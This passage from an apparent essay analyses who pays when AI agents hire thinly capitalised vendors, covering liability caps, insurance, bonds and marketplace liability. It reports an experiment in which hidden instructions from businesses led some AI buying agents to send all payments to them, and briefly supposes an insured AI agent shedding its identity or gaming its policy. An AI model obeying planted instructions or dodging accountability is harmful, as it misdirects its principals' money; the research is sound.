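The rule varies among American states. Texas is stricter than the institute recommends, according to SCOTXblog's *The economic loss rule in Texas is more restrictive than the Restatement*. In the case it describes, a contractor sued an architect whose errors had raised the cost of a building project. The contractor lost because the architect worked for the project's owner.

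English law is similar. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, considers a firm liable for economic harm only if it has a "special relationship" with the victim. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that this will generally involve a contract. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, the taskforce's draft statement on AI suggested that negligence cases may be rare in commercial settings because the chain of contracts will usually matter most. The final version, summarised in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), largely kept this position.

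The wholesaler still has some arguments against the conversion business. It could claim that the conversion business damaged its property by deleting the wholesaler's files, although the law is unsettled on whether data counts as property. It would have a better claim if the conversion business had sent it a certificate that the copies were complete, because courts allow tort claims against someone who gives information for the plaintiff to rely on. But a firm at the far end of a chain of automated hires probably doesn't know whose files it has.

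### When the bookkeeper pays for other firms' mistakes

The bookkeeper promised to keep the wholesaler's books, and hiring a sub-vendor for part of the work does not release it from that promise. It therefore owes the wholesaler damages even if its own agents made no mistake. If it had promised only to use reasonable care, it could argue that it is not liable because it chose the sub-vendor carefully, though this would be hard to show if its agent chose in a few seconds.

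In tort law, by contrast, a business is usually not liable for the negligence of an independent contractor. The exception is a "non-delegable" duty, which the business keeps even if it hires someone else to perform it. If the conversion business had leaked the payroll file, the warehouse workers would need such an exception to make the bookkeeper pay. Their loss is also purely financial, so they might have no tort claim against anyone unless a statute, such as a data protection law, gave them one.

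Once the bookkeeper has paid the wholesaler, it can try to recover the money by suing the migration business for breach of contract, and the migration business can in turn sue the conversion business. Many contracts also include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other party's losses from specified events, such as a lawsuit by a third party. The National Law Review advises clients to make sure that a vendor's indemnity covers its subcontractors, but a client can recover no more under an indemnity than the vendor is able to pay.

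Suppose the bookkeeper has $150,000 and pays the wholesaler in full. The bookkeeper can recover at most $9,000, which is the $4,000 that the migration business has plus the $5,000 it could collect from the conversion business. The bookkeeper therefore bears at least $91,000 of the loss. The wholesaler loses nothing, even though the other two firms have almost no money, and it needed to check only the bookkeeper's finances.

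The bookkeeper also has a strong reason to prevent the accident. Suppose it can reduce the risk as cheaply as the vendor in the earlier worked example, by keeping its own copy of the files and testing the firms its agent hires. With $91,000 to lose, it spends $2,208 on care and the risk falls to 1.1 per cent, close to the efficient level. It might spend less if its sub-vendors were rich, because it could then recover the whole loss from them.

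The conversion business caused the loss but may not pay any of it. The bookkeeper has no contract with it, and the owner of the migration business has little reason to sue, because anything her company collected would go to the bookkeeper. If she abandons the company, a liquidator could sue instead, but the claim is worth at most $5,000, which may not cover the legal costs. If the conversion business pays nothing, liability gives it no reason to be careful on its next job, and only clients can put pressure on it, by supervising its work or refusing to hire it.

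If the bookkeeper also has few assets, the wholesaler loses most of its protection. A bookkeeper with $20,000 could pay at most $29,000, including everything it recovered from the other two firms, and the wholesaler might have to share it with other creditors.

### What a liability cap does

A liability cap can leave the wholesaler no better off than if it had hired a vendor with little money. Suppose the bookkeeper has $150,000, charges $500 a month and caps its liability at 12 months' fees, or $6,000. If the wholesaler loses $100,000, it collects $6,000 and bears the other $94,000. The bookkeeper may recover its $6,000 from the firms below it, in which case it loses nothing.

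The cap also gives the bookkeeper the same incentives as a vendor that owns only $6,000, and in the worked example such a vendor spends nothing on care. The table shows the effect of higher caps if the bookkeeper could recover nothing from its sub-vendors. The price is the lowest that covers the cost of care and expected damages.

| Cap | Most the vendor can owe | Care | Accident risk | Price | Expected loss left with the client |
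|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year's fees | $6,000 | $0 | 10% | $600 | $9,400 |
| Twice that | $12,000 | $182 | 8.3% | $1,182 | $7,333 |
| Five times that | $30,000 | $1,099 | 3.3% | $2,099 | $2,333 |
| None | $100,000 | $2,303 | 1% | $3,303 | $0 |

Removing the liability cap of one year's fees would raise the price by $2,703 but save the client $9,400 in expected losses, so a client that knew these figures would pay the higher price.

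Vendors have good reasons to want caps on their liability. A bookkeeper may not know whether a client's files are worth $1,000 or $1 million, and a firm with 1,000 clients might not survive one fault that affected them all. The client knows more about what its records are worth and can copy or insure them. Farnsworth points out that a buyer might prefer to deal with a financial risk without making the seller bear it.

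A liability cap applies only to the parties that agreed to it. If the bookkeeper injures a stranger who has a valid tort claim, it owes the full amount, so it still has a reason to avoid such accidents.

### How common caps are

Almost all software contracts limit liability. Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) examines online software contracts signed between June 2025 and June 2026. Of these, 99 per cent cap liability at a multiple of the fees, and 96 per cent set the cap equal to the fees. The contracts start from Common Paper's own standard form, so the figures partly reflect that template.

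Other samples show much the same pattern. In Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability?* (2022), liability caps appear in almost 97 per cent of vendors' own forms and almost 93 per cent of negotiated agreements. Customers request unlimited liability in almost 53 per cent of their own forms, so they evidently tend to give way in negotiation.

AI vendors protect themselves at least as much as other software vendors do. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that, in a sample from the contract-rating company TermScout, 88 per cent of AI vendors cap their liability, compared with 81 per cent of online software vendors in general. Only 17 per cent of the AI contracts include a warranty on compliance with the product's documentation, compared with 42 per cent of the software contracts. According to Honigman's *AI insurance gap*, most AI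 vendor agreements cap total liability at 12 months' fees and count indemnities towards the cap. A promise to indemnify the client for subcontractors' mistakes may therefore add little to what the client can recover.

Customers have won some exceptions to liability caps. The share of Common Paper's contracts with unlimited liability for certain claims rose from 1.1 to 10.2 per cent in a year, although these claims tend to involve extreme conduct such as fraud or gross negligence. Another 6.9 per cent set a higher cap for particular claims, most often twice the fees. Some vendors have begun adding terms that make the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of AI output.

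A client may not even recover the amount of the cap. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) warns that many technology contracts exclude all liability for lost data and lost profits, and gives the example of an AI coding agent that deletes a database. Under such a contract the wholesaler might get nothing. And if the cap is limited to fees already paid, a client that has been with the bookkeeper for a week might collect $500.

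Most of these figures come from software companies, not from small firms that use agents to keep books or convert files. A small vendor can copy the same terms for free, so its contracts may well look similar, but the surveys do not show that.

### Can clients look after themselves?

Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), give the classic argument for treating clients differently from strangers. Someone who contracts with a company can look at its assets and adjust the terms of the deal, but a pedestrian cannot do this before the company's taxi hits him. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore keep limited liability for contract debts and abolish it for torts. Their test is whether the victim could have assessed the risk beforehand and declined to deal.

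By this test, the wholesaler is a voluntary creditor of the bookkeeper and an involuntary creditor of the conversion business, which it did not know existed. Tort law may still bar its claim against the conversion business because businesses can protect themselves by contract. The best defence of this result is that the wholesaler could have required the bookkeeper to accept liability for everyone it hired and to prove that it could pay. That seems fair if the wholesaler knew enough to ask for these terms.

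In the worked example, a vendor with $5,000 can charge as little as $500, compared with $3,303 for a solvent one. But it leaves $9,500 of expected loss unpaid, so its true cost to the client is $10,000. Finding out which vendor is solvent is therefore worth up to $6,697 to a client that would otherwise choose on price.

A thin vendor can charge $3,303, as a solvent vendor would, and keep the difference, which avoids a low price that could warn clients off. If half the vendors at that price are thin and clients cannot tell them apart, a client expects to bear $4,750 of unpaid loss plus the fee, or $8,053 in total. The client will turn down a job worth $6,000 that a solvent vendor could do for $3,303, so solvent vendors lose business. Amir and colleagues see a similar problem in AI legal services, whose users cannot check error rates. They compare it to the used-car market, where sellers have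 little reason to offer quality that buyers cannot see.

A good vendor could try to stand out by accepting more liability. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) models a liability cap as a signal that a provider's staff can still catch an AI system's mistakes. The signal works well among vendors rich enough to cover the losses they cause. Accepting full liability for a $100,000 loss costs such a vendor $1,000 per job in expected damages if it fails once in 100 jobs, and $10,000 if it fails once in ten. But a vendor with only $5,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so the same promise costs it $500 per job even if it fails once in ten. A client therefore can't judge a vendor's reliability from the liability it accepts without also checking its assets.

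Bauer's model includes this problem. In an illustrative calibration for private legal research and radiology in Britain, contract law would permit a large enough promise, but the providers' limited ability to pay makes that promise ineffective.

A well-written proposal does not help clients much either. Bauer cites a 2025 study of an online labour market by Galdin and Silbert, which found that before language models arrived, written applications helped to predict which workers would complete a job successfully, but afterwards they had essentially no predictive power.

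Clients can ask for accounts or proof of insurance instead. Accounts go out of date quickly, because an owner can withdraw the company's money the day after a client sees them. Insurance and bonds are harder to take back, but they protect the client only if they last until it can make a claim.

### Holding back payment

A client can also withhold some or all of the fee until it has checked the work. The vendor loses this money if the job fails, so withholding it affects the vendor's incentives as extra assets would. In the worked example, the fee is too small to make much difference. The vendor with $5,000 that charges $500 and gets nothing for a failed job has $5,500 to lose, which is not enough to make care worthwhile. Even a withheld fee of $3,303 would bring the total to only $8,303. Withholding a full year of bookkeeping fees would bring it to $11,000, but the vendor would then spend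 only $95 on care and the risk would still be 9.1 per cent.

Payment on acceptance therefore works best when the fee is large compared with the possible harm and the client can spot a failure quickly. A firm that orders a new website can test it before paying. The bookkeeper found the empty files within a week, so a two-week delay would have been long enough. A mistake in a tax return, however, might go unnoticed for years. Delayed payment is also hard on honest vendors with little cash, and a dishonest client can reject good work to avoid paying for it.

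The check may protect the client better than the withheld money does. If nobody can delete the originals until the bookkeeper has opened the copies, the main consequence of a failed conversion is having to repeat it. The wholesaler could get the same protection by keeping its own copy of everything it gives to a vendor, even if it doesn't know who else will handle the files. The argument that clients can protect themselves is therefore strong for lost data, but much weaker for harm that nobody can undo, such as a leaked payroll file or a payment to a thief.

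### How AI purchasing agents choose

The wholesaler's AI agent chose the bookkeeper, so the wholesaler's protection depends partly on what that agent looks for in a vendor. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and Boeing and BP use other AI tools to manage purchasing negotiations. These companies are big enough to insist on their own terms, but a furniture wholesaler may not be.

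The most detailed experiment on such markets is Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). It simulated a market in which customers' AI agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for orders. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and features at the lowest price.

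When given the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result for customers. But every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

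If purchasing agents behave this way in real markets, thin vendors will benefit. A vendor with automated quotes can reply in seconds, while a careful one may need time to look at the files, check its sub-vendors or ask its insurer. A client can reduce this advantage by telling its agent to wait until it has several offers.

Some businesses in the experiment tried to mislead the AI buyers with fake awards, invented popularity or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. Several weaker models sent more money to the dishonest businesses, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the businesses that used them. In some conditions, though, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time, so an agent that resists manipulation may still compare offers poorly. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare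 offers more carefully.

Short marketing claims can also influence AI buyers. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, offered AI models two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one, such as a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen it. They then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. Each of six such sentences led the models to choose the product at least 95 per cent of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to offset this preference ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. A popularity claim can be useful if it is true, but a new vendor can make the same claim on its first day, and the agent cannot check it from the listing alone.

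These experiments do not directly test whether agents protect their clients from vendors that cannot pay. The businesses in Magentic Marketplace differed in their offerings and prices, not in their ability to compensate a customer for a mistake. The AI shoppers in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) had to pick the best value for money from listings and prices alone, without knowing the products' true qualities. An agent in that position would probably choose the $500 vendor over the $3,303 one.

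Instructions change what agents choose. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested how GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, chose among Amazon sellers. Without guidance, the model tended to favour high ratings and picked the cheapest offer 48.4 per cent of the time. When told to prioritise price, it did so 70 per cent of the time. The wholesaler could likewise tell its agent to reject any vendor that has no insurance or will not take responsibility for its subcontractors. It costs almost nothing for an agent to ask every vendor for these terms, whereas only 13 per cent of the contracts in Common Paper's survey require the vendor to carry insurance.

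## Making vendors put up money in advance

Few clients ask a vendor for proof of insurance, and strangers whom the vendor might harm have no chance to ask. A law could require every vendor to show, before its first job, that money is available to pay for its mistakes. Legislators can set minimum assets, require a bond (money set aside for claims, or a third party's guarantee to pay them), or make liability insurance compulsory. They already impose such rules on drivers, building contractors, taxi firms and landfill owners.

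### Minimum assets and bonds

According to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), a minimum asset requirement helps mainly by keeping out the vendors that would take the least care. In the worked example, vendors with $10,000 or less spend nothing on care, so a minimum just above $10,000 would exclude them all. The minimum would not change how the other vendors behave, so one with $30,000 would still spend $1,099 on care instead of $2,303.

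The rule also excludes some vendors whose work is worth having. A careless vendor causes $10,000 of expected harm per job, but some clients may value the job at $15,000. Shavell proves that a minimum is worth imposing only if the average job is worth less than the expected harm it would cause without care ($10,000 here). The best minimum is always lower than the full harm. A vendor with $99,000 takes almost the same care as one with $100,000, so excluding the first would lose useful work and prevent hardly any harm.

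Many owners can raise more money if required to, and having it at stake makes them more careful. A bond is more reliable than a minimum bank balance, which the owner could soon withdraw. Suppose the migration business, which has $4,000, must deposit another $32,800. With $36,800 at stake under a negligence rule, full care costs slightly less than carelessness, so the business spends $2,303 on care and the accident risk falls from 10 to 1 per cent. As before, this assumes that a careless vendor pays for the whole loss, even if care might not have prevented it. Under strict liability, the business would spend only $1,303 on care with the same amount at stake.

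If the owner could earn 10 per cent a year on her money elsewhere, the deposit costs her $3,280 a year, or about $66 a job if she does 50 jobs a year. That is cheap for an owner who has the money, but an honest newcomer who doesn't have it cannot open. Friedman and Resnick raised this objection to large entry fees.

The deposit also has to grow with the number of jobs a vendor takes on at once. If a single $36,800 deposit covers ten jobs, the owner can lose it only once, however many of them fail. Her cheapest option is then to spend about $947 on each job, which leaves each with a 3.9 per cent risk of failure.

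A vendor without the cash to put up can buy a surety bond, which is a guarantee from a company that promises to pay claims if the vendor does not. The vendor's owner then has no more of her own money at stake than before. She becomes more careful only if the guarantor demands collateral or charges careless vendors more, and the guarantor must know how careful she is in order to set the right charge.

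### Compulsory insurance

Insurance has the same weakness, but it can admit vendors that could not raise a large deposit. Suppose the law requires full cover for the $100,000 loss. If the insurer can see what a vendor spends on care, the vendor takes full care and pays a premium of $1,000 a job, as in the earlier example. Its total cost is $3,303. Shavell proves that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement.

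If the insurer cannot observe care, a fully insured vendor saves $2,303 by taking no care. The insurer expects this and charges $10,000. Victims get paid, but the work is no safer than it was before the law. The premium acts as a tax that stops jobs worth less than the harm they cause, but it also stops some worthwhile ones. For example, a client who values a migration at $6,000 goes without it, although a careful vendor could have done the job for $3,303.

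Most of the statutes Shavell examined let a firm count its own assets towards the required amount, so it insures only the shortfall. In the worked example, a vendor with $30,000 would buy about $72,700 of cover for about $2,660 if the insurer cannot see how much care it takes. The premium leaves the vendor with less of its own money to lose, so its spending on care falls from $1,099 to $1,006 and the accident risk rises from 3.3 to 3.7 per cent. But its total expected cost rises from $2,099 to $4,663, so it now turns down jobs that are not worth the risk. The migration business would have to pay a premium of about $10,670 but has only $4,000, so it could work only if a client or lender advanced the money.

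Shavell finds that when care is hidden, either kind of requirement may be better, depending on whether careless work or too much work is the bigger problem. He also thinks such requirements tend to do more harm than good when a firm's victims are its own customers, because customers who understand the risk will already pay a risky firm less. This is a good argument against making the bookkeeper insure for its clients' benefit, but not against making it insure for harm to strangers.

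### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence on requiring money in advance comes from oil and gas. When a well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it with cement so that oil and salt water do not leak into groundwater. Some operators dissolved their companies first and left the state to pay for the plugging. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened when Texas made it harder for operators to do this.

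Texas had required bonds from some operators since 1991, and a 2001 law extended the requirement to all of them. Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal date depended on when the operator had first applied for a licence, according to Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), so the order in which operators needed bonds was largely random. Boomhower could therefore compare operators that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not need one yet.

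The share of operators leaving the industry rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a normal rate of about 10 per cent a year. Most of those that left were small. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* shows that 28 per cent of the smallest fifth left in the year the rule took effect, up from 17 per cent the year before, while the rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7 per cent. Firms with poor environmental records were more likely to leave. The smaller firms that stayed cut production by about 5 per cent, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

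After the rule, the number of unplugged wells that departing firms left for the state to deal with fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter, and blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active rigs.

The evidence on departures is stronger than the evidence on pollution, which mostly compares Texas before and after the change. Boomhower also used Louisiana, which did not change its rules at the same time, as a comparison. With that comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts shrinks to 51 per cent, and the other main results barely change. Another check, relevant to disposable vendors, addresses the possibility that some apparent departures were owners merging their own companies. Of the 10,489 operators, 1,175 had a known connection to at least one other,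 but treating each connected group as one firm gives very similar results.

Small operators typically bought guarantees instead of depositing cash. According to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, the price depended on a driller's finances and safety history. Guarantors could assess drillers because a well stays where it is, the state knows who operates it, and an inspector can see whether it has been plugged. A company guaranteeing data migrations would have to work harder to learn as much about a vendor.

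### How a requirement loses its value

Legislators usually write these requirements as fixed sums. Federal rules require most American trucking companies that carry general freight for hire across state lines to have at least $750,000 of liability cover, and that figure has not changed since 1985. Consumer prices have roughly tripled since then, so restoring the minimum's original value would take well over $2 million.

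Inflation would also erode the $36,800 bond. If prices tripled, the bond would be worth about $12,270 at the worked example's prices. The owner would then spend $204 on care, and the accident risk would rise back to 8.2 per cent. Much of the fall in care would come early, because under negligence a stake slightly below the threshold cuts spending on care from $2,303 to about $1,300. A law could avoid this by linking the bond amount to prices or to the value of the records a vendor handles.

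Oil and Gas Watch reports that Texas's bond amounts date from the early 1990s and fall far short of the $20,000 to $40,000 it now costs to plug a well. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported nearly 8,900 inactive wells with no established owner. On federal land, the old minimum bond amounts dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and the government had never adjusted them for inflation, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2025).

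Owners can also move the liability to a firm that has less to lose. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, found that American oil and gas wells often change hands, especially low-earning ones, which tend to go to low-revenue firms. The transferred wells produce about as much as similar ones in later years, but their owners are less likely to plug them. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, gives a typical plugging cost of $20,000 to $180,000, so an owner can gain a lot from such a sale if the bond does not rise with the cost. A bookkeeper could do something similar by passing its riskiest files to a sub-vendor that has posted only the minimum bond.

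### What AI vendors can buy in late 2026

Insurance written specifically for AI agents is only just reaching small firms. In November 2026 the American insurer Cowbell announced a policy for small and medium-sized businesses whose AI agents act for them. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), it will be available from 1 January 2027. It pays out after an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing inaccurate output.

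The policy covers some of the business's own losses, such as money an agent pays to a fraudster, as well as claims by other people. The announced examples of these claims include discrimination, copyright infringement, bodily injury and property damage. The wholesaler would want to check the wording, because it is unclear whether deleted ledgers count as property. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, adds that brokers will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis. This usually means that state guarantee funds will not pay claims if the insurer fails.

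Ordinary business insurance is becoming less dependable for AI vendors. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability policies and through the professional policies that cover bad work, and that most insured businesses have not checked theirs. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) links Cowbell's new policy to exclusions drafted by ISO, whose standard wording many American insurers use. Other policies do not mention AI at all, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to a think-tank report described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). The wholesaler's purchasing agent may therefore learn very little from a certificate of insurance without also reading the exclusions.

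Erin Kenneally, interviewed in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), thinks insurers are excluding AI from their policies faster than they are adding cover for it, and says that most companies have not bought AI-specific cover. Kenneally's company sells evidence to help insurers price AI risks, so it benefits if people see a gap in the market. But the reports of spreading exclusions are consistent with Kenneally's view.

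### Deposits and capital for agents

Software can also hold a vendor's money. In escrow, it keeps the client's payment until someone confirms the work. In staking, the vendor locks up its own money, usually in a cryptocurrency, and loses it if an agreed judge finds that the job failed. A stake works like a bond and can pay out within minutes and across borders, but a $500 stake gives the owner no more reason to be careful than $500 in the vendor's bank account would.

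ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, provides a common format for listing agents, client feedback and checks on their work. It does not require a deposit, and leaves penalties to other systems that may be built on it. Under a proposed design called "insured agents", an insurer would put up the deposit in return for a premium. That would let in vendors with little cash, but the insurer would struggle, as insurers usually do, to find out how careful each one is. Someone must also decide whether a job failed, and while a program can check whether a file arrived, it can't check whether nine years of accounts are right.

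Pearson goes further and considers requiring capital from agents that nobody can trace to a responsible person. The model is banking, where regulators require shareholders to have enough of their own money at risk. For this to work, an agent would need a lasting identity, a reason to want money, and assets a court could seize. Agents cannot legally own assets today, so the essay is a thought experiment. Pearson expects that capital might make a mostly well-behaved agent more cautious but would not stop a malicious one. He also warns that too high a requirement would push activity out of the regulated system.

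An agent that must post capital before it registers also has to earn or borrow that capital first, so it must already have been doing business unregistered. A vendor with a human owner avoids these difficulties because the owner can put up the money and will care about losing it. Shruti Rajagopalan, whom Pearson cites, proposes something closer to this arrangement, in which the responsible party would have to show financial backing in proportion to what the agent is allowed to do before the agent may hold a wallet or make transactions.

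### When insurance makes vendors careful

Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) offers a two-step test. The first step is to look for a reason firms take too little care without insurance, such as a lack of assets. The second is to ask whether insurers can and will correct it, which depends on the kind of risk, the kind of customer, the insurer and the market's structure.

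Small AI vendors that could harm strangers clearly pass the first step. Trout expects insurance to help most with rare disasters that hit outsiders, and less when the victims are customers, because market pressure already gives firms some reason to be careful. Since firms with few assets seldom insure voluntarily, Trout concludes that the law must require them to.

The second step is harder. Insurers commonly make customers bear part of each loss, but this does little when the customer has as little to lose as the migration business. The insurer would have to inspect the vendor's work, link the premium to what it found, or refuse cover. In the worked example, observing care lowers the cost of a job from $10,000 to $3,303, so inspection is worthwhile if it costs less than $6,697 a job. For a job that could do only $5,000 of harm, the expected loss without care is $500, and a thorough inspection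 could easily cost more.

Trout acknowledges that critics of the idea point to insurers that charged too little in order to win customers, or that encouraged customers to complete checklists instead of reducing risk. A study by Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, cited in Boomhower's 2015 work, offers more encouraging evidence from pollution. It found that underground storage tanks in seven states leaked less after their owners had to buy private insurance. But AI vendors, unlike the tank owners, depend on the same few software suppliers, so an insurer of 1,000 vendors that rent the same AI model could receive 1,000 claims in a week.

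Trout's own proposal covers the companies that build the most advanced AI models, not firms that use those models to keep books. It would require those developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly, and would bar each from insuring itself through a subsidiary. A single insurer can study a few large developers closely, but would find it much harder to do the same for thousands of small vendors, many of them new. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the subject, though the company did not fund the research.

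### Vendors with no past

An insurer that cannot watch a vendor can try to judge the vendor by its record. Suppose half of new vendors are careful and have a 1 per cent risk on each job, while the other half take no care and have a 10 per cent risk. The table shows what an insurer would charge for full cover if it knew only each vendor's record.

| Vendor's record | Premium per job |
|---|---|
| New | $5,500 |
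| Ten jobs without an accident | $3,504 |
| Fifty jobs without an accident | $1,076 |
| Accident on its only job | $9,182 |

A careful new vendor pays a premium of $5,500 for cover that should cost $1,000, and needs dozens of jobs without a failure to prove that it is careful. An owner whose first job failed can close her company, open another for $500 and pay the new vendor's premium instead of the higher one charged after a failure. This saves her $3,682 on every job. If so many owners do this that three-quarters of new vendors are careless, the premium rises to $7,750 for all new vendors, including honest ones.

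Insurers can ask about the owner's past instead of the company's, as car insurers ask about the driver, but this works only if they know who the owner is. Pearson describes a worse case, in which the insured party is itself an AI agent. The agent might abandon its legal identity after a claim, or learn to behave so that the policy doesn't cover the harm it causes.

An insurer could test a new AI vendor's agent on 1,000 sample migrations in an afternoon, far more trial jobs than a new human bookkeeper could do before meeting a client. At the risks assumed here, a careful vendor's agent would fail about ten and a careless one's about 100, so the insurer could tell them apart without a track record. But the owner could still switch to a cheaper model or skip the backups the next day, and real files may be messier than the samples.

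The insurer would therefore need to keep monitoring the vendor. Amir and colleagues propose this for AI legal services, with continuous checks against agreed error limits and premiums that depend on the results. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that has raised $10 million and wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and cover the remaining risk with its own money. If that works, insurers could observe much of the care that matters, and the $1,000 premium would be more realistic than the $10,000 one. Harbor's approach is still a plan, and it would require vendors to let an outsider see their clients' files.

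A cash deposit requires no forecast of the vendor's behaviour. If the migration business destroys the ledgers, its owner loses the $32,800 whether or not she closes the company, and she must find another $32,800 before she can open the next one. But if a mistake takes years to surface, she may have taken back her deposit and stopped trading by then. Insurance may also have ended by then, and many professional policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force.

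## Making someone with assets answer for the vendor

A migration business with no deposit and no insurance may have ties to a firm with plenty of money, such as a marketplace that listed it, a larger vendor that hired it, or a bank that financed it. If the law makes one of these firms pay for the lost ledgers, the wholesaler is more likely to collect. Whether the migration business also becomes more careful depends on how well the paying firm can monitor the business and influence its work.

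The law has two main ways to make another party pay for a vendor's wrong. Vicarious liability applies even if that party did nothing wrong itself, as when an employer pays because its delivery driver hit a cyclist. Negligent selection, which American lawyers often call negligent hiring, applies only if the party was careless in choosing whom to hire. Hirers are seldom vicariously liable for independent contractors, so the victims of a vendor with few assets often have to argue negligent selection.

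### Choosing, watching and pricing vendors

Suppose a marketplace must pay any damages its vendors cannot. As in the insurance example, half of new vendors are careful and have a 1 per cent risk of destroying $100,000 of records on a job, while the other half are careless and have a 10 per cent risk. Each vendor has $4,000, so the marketplace pays the remaining $96,000 when records are destroyed. If the marketplace admits everyone, it expects to pay $5,280 a job. If it tests each vendor's agent on sample files and turns away the careless ones, it expects to pay $960, so testing is worthwhile if it costs less than $4,320 a job.

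A marketplace that can observe how carefully vendors work can charge them accordingly. It would need to charge a careful vendor $960 a job and a careless one $9,600, which is more than the careless vendor owns.

Under a negligent-selection rule, a marketplace that runs the test owes nothing if a court considers the test reasonable, so it has good reason to run the test under either rule. But under negligent selection, the victims bear the remaining $960, and the marketplace gains nothing by improving the test or asking vendors for insurance.

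A court could decide that a reasonable check includes asking whether the vendor can pay. In *Becker v. Interstate Properties* (1977), a federal appeals court applying New Jersey law let an injured construction worker pursue a claim against a developer that had hired a poorly insured subcontractor. Few other American courts have adopted that rule. They usually ask whether the contractor was competent, and a competent vendor may still be unable to pay damages.

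### How full liability can make accidents more likely

Making the solvent party pay can lead the vendor to take less care if the solvent party cannot see how careful the vendor is. Pitchford (1995) showed this for banks in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, written when American courts were holding some lenders responsible for their borrowers' pollution. A bank that may have to pay for an accident demands higher repayments. It can collect them only when no accident happens, because an accident leaves the borrower with nothing. The borrower then has less to gain from avoiding an accident, so it takes less care.

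The same thing happens in the worked example if a marketplace covers the part of the loss that a vendor cannot pay, charges the vendor an upfront fee equal to the expected cost of doing so, and cannot observe how careful the vendor is. The fee acts like the insurance premium that made the vendor with $30,000 less careful.

| Vendor's assets | Risk if the marketplace is not liable | Marketplace's fee if it is | Care after paying the fee | Risk after paying the fee |
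|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 6.7% | $9,444 | $0 | 10% |
| $50,000 | 2% | $1,043 | $1,588 | 2.04% |

Without the fee, the vendor with $15,000 would spend $405 on care. Paying the fee leaves it with only $5,556 to lose, so it spends nothing on care. The migration business could not pay the fee.

The effect disappears if the client pays the fee on top of the price, because the vendor's own money is untouched. The vendor takes the same care as before, the victim is compensated, and the higher price prevents some jobs, as it does under compulsory insurance. When nobody can observe the vendor's care, full liability can do little better than this.

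Pitchford concluded that a lender should be liable for only part of the harm. Balkenborg (2001) replied that this conclusion depends on who has the bargaining power. In Pitchford's model, lenders compete and break even, but a lender that can dictate terms may respond to higher liability by rewarding the borrower more for avoiding accidents. A dominant marketplace might do the same for its vendors, while a small one competing for them probably could not.

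### *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II*

Freight brokers match companies with goods to move to trucking firms, or carriers. According to *A review of Montgomery v Caribe Transport II, LLC et al* (Moghaddam, 2026), about 28,000 American brokers arrange transport for a third of the country's freight, using more than 780,000 carriers. Brokers do for trucking roughly what an AI marketplace would do for migration businesses.

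Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his tractor-trailer, which was stopped on the shoulder of an Illinois highway. The truck's driver worked for Caribe Transport II. C.H. Robinson, one of the largest brokers, had arranged the shipment. Montgomery alleged that Caribe had only a "conditional" federal safety rating and that regulators had faulted its driver qualifications, working hours and maintenance.

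Montgomery sued the broker for both vicarious liability and negligent hiring. The vicarious claim failed because Caribe was an independent contractor, as Oyez's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* explains. Its agreement with the broker gave Caribe exclusive control over its staff and how they worked. The lower courts also dismissed the negligent-hiring claim, holding that a 1994 federal law barred it. That law stops states from regulating carriers' prices, routes and services, and Congress extended it to brokers in 1995.

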